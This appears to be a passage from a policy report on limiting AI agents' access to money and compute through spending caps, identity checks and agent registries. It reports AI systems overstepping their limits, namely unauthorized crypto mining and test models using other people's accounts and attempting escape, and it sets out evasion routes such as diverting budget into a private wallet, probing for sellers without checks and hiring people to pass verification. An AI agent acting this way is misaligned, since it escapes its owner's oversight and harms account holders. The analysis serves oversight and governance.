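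An attacker could also use a gift to get an agent to run his commands, and a credential offered as a gift might belong to someone else. One OpenLife agent received a credential for a software service in an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. This did no serious harm.

### Wallets and sellers that ask for no name

Qu and colleagues stress that no one can disable an agent's own cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the payment network. Companies are making these wallets easier for agents to use. Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) announced free tools that let agents pay over the Lightning Network, a system for fast bitcoin payments, without identifying themselves.

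The same tools can also help an owner keep control. Lightning Labs recommends keeping the signing key on a separate machine and giving the agent a credential that can only make payments. This works only if the owner, not the agent, sets up the wallet.

A new wallet is empty, and the agent can most easily fund it from its owner's budget. If the laboratory lets the agent pay any address, the agent can send $50 a month to its own wallet without exceeding the $500 cap. A list of approved recipients would prevent a direct transfer but might not prevent an indirect one, such as a purchase from an approved seller who then sends a refund to a different address.

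Once the agent has money, buying is easy. With x402, a signed payment can take the place of an account. *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, a podcast episode with the developer Roland Bewick, lists one company that rents servers for bitcoin without checking identity and another that sells calls to AI models without requiring an account. Bewick, whose employer makes bitcoin wallets, argues that people who tie their agents' activity to their own names will run into serious problems, and that an agent should have its own wallet instead of its owner's credit card.

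A separate wallet with a small balance protects the owner's other money. But if the wallet isn't in the owner's name and the seller doesn't know who the owner is, the seller has nobody to contact when a server paid for from the wallet causes trouble, and the owner may never learn that the server exists.

The price of computing remains an obstacle. A small server that can run the program controlling an agent costs a few dollars a month, but the program still has to buy model calls. To run a large model itself, the agent would need the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and expensive hardware, such as the eight-GPU machine that would use up $500 in about nine hours.

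### Other people's accounts

An agent that uses someone else's account may need neither money nor an identity. It needs a working credential, or a service that its owner has left open to anyone. Any bill goes to the account's real owner, so a spending cap on the agent does not limit this source, though it can limit how much the agent puts into a wallet.

Such access is hard to keep, because the account's owner can change the password or shut down the machine as soon as they notice something wrong. An agent that depends on it has to stay hidden or keep finding new accounts. The laboratory may also face claims from the account's owner. These could be much larger than $500, because a cap on the agent's spending doesn't limit the damage the laboratory may have to pay for.

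Need alone doesn't seem to drive agents to get money or compute from outside their owner's accounts. Masumori and colleagues did not observe their agents trying to seize resources or escape containment, although the agents were running out of money. The researchers caution that the experiment was too contained to show that such agents are safe.

### What evaluators have measured

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

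The models did best at obtaining compute and money. They struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and to keep their access to it. The tasks were simplified, so a model that passed an identity check in the test might fail one at a real bank.

A real attempt would also require several successes in a row. If an agent had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four in only 13% of attempts. But over ten attempts, it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The safety provided by difficult stages therefore depends on whether a failed attempt alerts anyone.

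By late October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's blog listed no newer results from these tests, but other evaluators had studied related abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the most capable models then in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It asked whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it.

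METR's agents worked inside AI companies, close to large amounts of compute, so the laboratory's agent would have a harder start. METR also admits that needing to stay on good terms with the companies influenced some of its judgments. Even so, its conclusion fits the earlier test results, in which agents were better at getting resources than at keeping them.

That gap may be closing. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its findings probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in a test environment built by Palisade Research, agents' success rate at copying themselves to other computers rose from 6% to 81% in a year.

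### Two incidents

Agents have also used resources they weren't supposed to without being asked. Axios reports that an agent called ROME, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, attempted unauthorized cryptocurrency mining during training and set off internal security alarms. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, models it was testing used other people's accounts on four outside services. Claims Journal reported that the models also ran code that month on computing resources that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open.

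Mining turns computing into money, so ROME's attempt could have turned compute delegated to it into money from outside its owner's accounts. The OpenAI models took outside resources directly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls the July incident a clear case of "unauthorized resource acquisition".

OpenAI believes its models were fixated on solving the test, and the accounts seem to have been a means to that end rather than a goal in themselves. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left out some of the usual safeguards, so a model in ordinary use should be less likely to behave this way. But even an agent with a narrow task may have a use for outside accounts.

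### The case that separation fails

If an agent can get money or compute elsewhere, a cap may only change where it gets them. This may even make matters worse for the owner, because buying compute through the laboratory's account leaves a record there and using a free service does not. In the case that Wiblin describes, a larger credit would have kept the agent on the model its user had chosen.

Outside money can also weaken controls that rely on people. An agent with its own money might pay someone to complete a step that only a person can perform, such as phone verification. Qu and colleagues point to a website where agents can already hire humans for tasks in the physical world.

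The most serious possibility is that the agent no longer needs its owner. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence, from an agent that depends on a sponsor to one that pays its own costs, copies itself and rewrites its own code when conditions change. The table applies their idea to the laboratory.

| What the agent has outside | If the laboratory cuts off its access | What the agent then depends on |
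|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent stops | Nothing, because it has stopped |
| Money, while it still runs on the laboratory's machines and model account | The agent stops, and the money stays in its wallet | Nothing, unless someone restarts it |
| Money, a machine and model calls | The agent continues | One host and one seller of model calls |
| Copies of itself with several hosts | The copies continue | Starting new copies faster than hosts remove them |

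For the last row, Qu and colleagues give the condition

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown),

where the two rates are how often new copies start and how often somebody shuts one down. If the agent starts three copies a week and hosts remove two, the number grows by one a week. If some obstacle slows the agent to one new copy a week, the number falls. But the copies also have to meet the break-even condition. A group that grows quickly and loses money will run out of it sooner, unless it uses other people's machines and doesn't pay.

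Qu and colleagues conclude that centralized control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries. This is probably right about the world as a whole, since somebody may deliberately release an agent with its own wallet and no owner. It is a weaker objection to separating control, because the laboratory only needs to keep its own agents from ending up this way, and a measure that makes this rarer is useful.

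### The case that separation still helps

The laboratory's accounts stay protected however much money or compute the agent has elsewhere. An agent with $10,000 in its own wallet can't raise the limit on the laboratory's card or log in to the laboratory's bank account. The laboratory can lose at most $500 a month through the capped accounts, although it may also face claims for what the agent does outside them.

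Separation can also slow the agent's growth by limiting what it starts with. Suppose an agent could earn a return of *g* a month on any money it diverted. Reducing its starting money by a factor of *k* would delay it by

ln *k* / ln(1 + *g*) months.

If its money grows 20% a month, an agent that diverted $500 would have $5,000 after about 13 months, and one that diverted only $50 would need about 25. At 100% a month, cutting the diverted amount from $500 to $50 would delay the agent by only 3.3 months. If the agent loses money, as the OpenLife agents did, it never reaches $5,000, and a cap on its starting money also limits how long it can last. The cap is therefore most effective against agents that can't yet cover their costs, and becomes much less effective as agents get better at earning money.

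Requiring the agent to buy everything through one account also makes breaches easier to recognize. Any other account, wallet or server breaks the laboratory's rule, so nobody has to judge whether it looks suspicious. If the agent already uses a mixture of personal cards, free trials and borrowed logins, one more account won't stand out.

But a breach is noticed only if someone is monitoring the right systems. ROME's attempt at mining set off alarms in its developers' own systems, while OpenAI was slower to notice what its models had done. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that the models began trying to escape around July 9 and that staff found the evidence in system logs on the weekend of July 18. The logs had recorded the activity, but for about nine days nobody connected it with the company's own test. Payment records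 would not have revealed it any sooner, because the models used the accounts without buying anything, so an owner also has to monitor which outside services the agent contacts.

### What the outcome depends on

Separation still works while the agent needs its owner to run. As long as the program that controls the agent is on the laboratory's machine and its model calls go through the laboratory's account, cutting off both will stop the agent even if it has money elsewhere. The laboratory should check whether the agent has outside machines and model access before checking for outside money.

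How much money or compute a harmful act requires also matters. If the laboratory's agent needs weeks of time on expensive GPUs, a $500 cap is a serious obstacle, because free services and small gifts won't provide that much compute. If it needs only one message or a single call to a free model, the cap is irrelevant, and the laboratory has to restrict what the agent can reach. A list of permitted websites, enforced outside the agent's machine, would block most of the outside sources at once and keep the agent from looking for others.

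An agent with a cap on its money or compute is less likely to look for more elsewhere if it can easily ask for an increase. The request gives the owner a chance to refuse, and an honest agent no longer has to choose between failing its task and finding another source. This won't restrain an agent that expects a refusal and is willing to act without permission. The laboratory has to rely on monitoring that agent and being able to shut it down before it has somewhere else to run.

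Separation can no longer stop an agent once the agent has a machine, a supply of model calls, and enough income or stolen access to keep both. The laboratory can still protect its own accounts, but only the companies that host the agent and sell it model calls can switch it off, and they may not know whose agent it is.

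## Identity checks on those who open accounts

An agent's owner can't limit an account it doesn't know about, but the company that opens the account can check who the customer is. In finance, this check is called "know your customer", or KYC. If every bank, wallet company and cloud provider made such checks, an agent would find it harder to get money or compute without a person's help. The law requires banks to make these checks, but mostly doesn't require cloud providers to.

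| Company | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Must identify its customers and verify who they are | The same, under national laws that a single EU regulation is due to largely replace on July 10, 2027 |
| Issuer of prepaid cards | Must identify holders of reloadable cards, but usually not buyers of ordinary gift cards | Countries may waive checks on some cards that hold up to €150, but not for online payments above €50 |
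| Stablecoin issuer | Regulators proposed a rule in June 2026 | Must identify the customers it deals with directly |
| Cloud provider | The government proposed a rule in January 2024 but hasn't adopted it | No general requirement |

### Banks and cards

A US bank collects a new customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. It must then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It can check a passport, for example, or compare the details with a credit agency's records. For a company, it generally also has to identify the main owners and someone who controls the business. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency behind these rules, invited comments in November on changes to the due diligence requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Bessent Says Proposed FinCEN Rule Cuts Bank Red Tape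 to Fight Crime* (2026).

These rules require a person or company behind the account, but they don't require a person to fill in the form. If the laboratory's agent had the right documents, it could complete the form itself. A person has to take part if the bank asks for a director's signature, or for a live video to compare with a passport. Without such a step, the check confirms that the customer exists but not that the customer knows about the application.

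A virtual card usually needs no new identity check, because it is another number on an account whose owner the issuer has already identified. Nobody has to identify the agent that will use the card.

### Stablecoins

US rules for stablecoin issuers are still incomplete. The GENIUS Act, the federal stablecoin law, takes effect on January 18, 2027. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC, a bank regulator, finished its main rule in October but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule.

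*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal by FinCEN and four other regulators, would require stablecoin issuers to check customers' identities when they open accounts. Issuers would collect the same minimum information that banks do, according to the National Law Review's *Customer Identification Requirements Proposed for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Long, Patel and colleagues explain in *Banking Regulators Propose Customer Identification Rules Under the GENIUS Act* (2026) that even state-supervised issuers would also have to keep records and compare customers with government lists. The law firm Troutman (2026) expects a final rule in 2027 and compliance 12 months later, so issuers may not have to make these checks until 2028.

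Even then, an issuer would check only its direct customers. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that regulators provisionally rejected a wider, "global" duty as unfeasible. But a coin may pass through several wallets before anyone exchanges it for dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026). If a stranger sends $50 in stablecoins to a wallet that the laboratory's agent created, the agent can spend them with an x402 seller that doesn't require an account, without ever becoming the issuer's customer.

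In the EU, when a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and his self-held wallet, the exchange has to assess whether he controls the wallet. The rule doesn't cover transfers between two self-held wallets, because no exchange is involved. In the United States, FinCEN has abandoned a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border transfers, including cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

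### The US proposal for cloud providers

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's cloud proposal, responds to foreign hackers who rent American servers and replace them before investigators catch up. It would require providers to collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and internet address. Providers would have to verify the identities of only foreign customers and any foreigner who controls a customer or owns at least 25% of it.

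The proposal covers free trials, which would close one of the easiest routes for an agent with no money. It doesn't cover domain registration or American companies' foreign subsidiaries. An American laboratory's agent would have to supply details, but nobody would have to verify them. The provider would also have to decide whether a customer is American before verifying the customer's identity, so an agent that gave a false American name and address might avoid the check.

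The proposed rule isn't in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, and Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* records no step since the consultation closed in April 2024. Without the rule, providers decide what to ask customers. Companies that commented on an earlier draft told the bureau that they had no standard list, but normally required an email address and a payment method. A cloud provider may therefore be relying on the identity check done by the bank that issued the customer's card. If the provider accepts gift cards, even that check may be missing.

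A newer US rule does depend on who rents the computers, but it applies only at a very large scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes export controls that took effect on November 19. Suppliers need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is roughly 95 of AWS's eight-GPU machines, so the rule wouldn't affect an agent that rented one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had treated cloud computing as outside its export controls since 2009.

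### Monitoring after sign-up

A check at sign-up can't show who uses the account later. If the laboratory passes the check and gives its agent the login, or a thief steals the login, the account still counts as verified. Monitoring tracks the account's activity instead. Banks watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious payments. In April, FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, proposed anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties for stablecoin issuers (FinCEN and OFAC, 2026).

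Such monitoring is meant to find crime, but an agent that breaks only its owner's rules may do nothing that looks criminal. A bank has no reason to report a $20 payment for a server. Cloud providers could look for unusual computing patterns, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that even dangerous uses, such as searching software for vulnerabilities, may not reliably stand out from other heavy use. An agent on one small machine would be even harder to find.

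An identity check may also succeed without the owner learning that an account was opened. If the agent opens a second account in the laboratory's name, the provider can verify that the laboratory exists and then send messages about the account to the mailbox the agent gave. Providers could prevent this by confirming each new business account through a contact the business had registered beforehand. A stricter check of the laboratory's documents would help less, because the documents are genuine.

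### Know your agent

Under "know your agent" proposals, sellers would identify the software as well as its owner. Gong argues that market participants need to know who authorized an agent's action and what mandate limited it. Different records provide different parts of this information.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check on the owner | The customer is a real person or company | Whether the owner knows about the agent's purchase |
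| Entry in a registry open to anyone | The agent has the key listed in the entry | Who controls the agent |
| Registration by a verified organization | Which organization is responsible for the agent | What the agent may do |
| Signed delegation from a named owner | What the owner allowed this agent to do, and until when | Whether someone has hijacked the agent |
| Reputation score | How others rated the agent's past dealings | Whether the ratings are honest, and what the agent will do next |

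*Provable Authority* combines the third and fourth records. An organization first registers the agent, listing its public key, who is responsible for it and which tools it may use. A verified person with authority in the organization then grants the agent permission for a stated purpose, with limits on sellers, amounts and time. The grant also states whether the agent may pass its authority on to another agent.

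Suppose a cloud provider required both records before opening an account for the laboratory's agent. The provider would check the agent's signature, then look up the grant to confirm that the laboratory hadn't withdrawn it. If the grant covered only datasets, the provider would refuse to rent the agent a machine. A thief who had only a copy of the grant couldn't use it, as is also true of an open AP2 mandate.

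This would give the laboratory some control over accounts outside its own organization, which no card limit or cloud policy can do. It works only if the agent can't sign grants itself and the provider can verify that the signing key belongs to the laboratory. *Provable Authority* comes from ChainIT, which sells identity products. It describes a design and doesn't show that sellers would adopt the system.

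An agent can also avoid the system by not disclosing that it is an agent. It can fill in a sign-up form through a browser, as a person would, or send requests to a programming interface, as ordinary software does. Its lack of registration doesn't reveal that it is an agent, because people and ordinary programs aren't registered either. The signatures that card networks use to recognize agents have the same weakness.

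Registration is compulsory in practice only if sellers turn away all unregistered software and can reliably tell software from people. Telling them apart is getting harder as models get better at passing identity checks, and an agent with money can pay a person to help. Registration is therefore a poor way to find agents that are exceeding their authority, though it works well for an honest owner who wants to show that an agent is authorized.

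### Whether the checks complete the owner's controls

The argument for identity checks is that the owner limits its own accounts and everyone else refuses to serve an agent without a known owner. Even if every bank, exchange and cloud provider checked its customers, some outside sources of compute, money or accounts would remain open.

| Outside source | What universal checks would change |
|---|---|
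| Earned money | The agent would need a named person to receive money in a bank account, but not in a self-held wallet |
| Gifts | Little. A donor could send coins or lend an account that had already passed a check |
| A self-held wallet | The agent could still create one, but couldn't exchange its coins for dollars without a named customer |
| Sellers that need no account | Cloud sellers would have to identify their customers. Sellers of data or model calls might not |
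| Other people's accounts | Nothing. The real customer has already passed the check |

Checks are also far from universal, and for a small purchase the agent needs only one seller that doesn't make them. If a share *p* of sellers check identity and the agent tries *n* of them at random, the chance that it finds at least one that doesn't is

1 − *p*ⁿ.

If 99% of sellers check their customers' identities, an agent that tries 100 sellers at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one that doesn't. An agent can try 100 websites quickly, and its chances will be higher if it searches for sellers that advertise anonymity.

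Getting every seller to take part would be difficult, partly because nobody knows how many there are. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 American firms, depending on how many telecommunications resellers also sell cloud services. Sellers abroad would add to the total. Some companies that commented on the proposal warned that customers might move to foreign providers, and others warned that skilled attackers would get past the checks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the proposal's aim but expected it to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

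Large sellers can pressure small ones to check their customers. Under the proposal, an American provider would have to stop supplying a foreign reseller within 30 days of evidence that the reseller wasn't checking its customers. This could get many small sellers to comply without a regulator having to find each one, but it wouldn't affect a seller that owns its machines.

The number of sellers matters less if the agent needs a lot of compute. A small seller may have a spare server but not hundreds of GPUs, so checks by the few companies that have that many could block a large project. The agent might still divide the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its computing across several, or across countries. Dividing the work is easier for many separate copies of an agent than for a job whose machines have to exchange data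 constantly.

Freely downloadable models make small sellers more useful to an agent, because it can run such a model on a rented machine instead of buying access to one from a company that checks its customers' identities. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews research on controlling AI through cloud companies and other intermediaries, and finds such control necessary but insufficient. The same seems true of identity checks, which can make it difficult for an agent to get large amounts of compute or turn its coins into dollars, but won't stop it from renting one cheap server.

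### Privacy, exclusion and market power

Checking everyone's identity would mean collecting a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that a provider can't reliably identify foreign customers without collecting and keeping information on every American customer. The bureau's proposal includes some protections. It doesn't require national identification numbers, restricts who may see the records, and sets the retention period at two years after the account closes or was last used.

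Another answer is to check only large customers, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes. Most people could then rent a server without proving who they are. But customers could avoid the check by splitting their purchases among sellers. If sellers checked only customers who spent more than $1,000 a month, an agent could spend $25,000 a month across 25 sellers without being checked. Sellers could detect this by sharing records, but that would bring back much of the privacy problem.

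*Beyond Training* adds that monitoring each request to a model intrudes on users more than monitoring occasional training runs. An owner worried about unknown accounts may therefore prefer an identity check at sign-up, which doesn't require the seller to monitor what the customer does.

Checks also exclude legitimate customers, such as people who lack the right documents or whose details don't match a database. The bureau would require providers to offer a remedy to customers they wrongly reject. Providers could also give unverified customers small accounts that expire, like the test accounts that Stripe deletes after seven days. An agent could use these accounts too, but it would have to keep replacing them.

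The cost of checking customers falls more heavily on small sellers. Of the 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the bureau's estimate, about 99% had 500 or fewer employees. The proposal would let American resellers use their supplier's identification program, which would save them money but make them more dependent on the supplier.

Agent registries raise the same concern about market power as the card networks' schemes do. Sellers could accept any registry that meets a published standard, but they would then have to judge whether each one checks owners properly.
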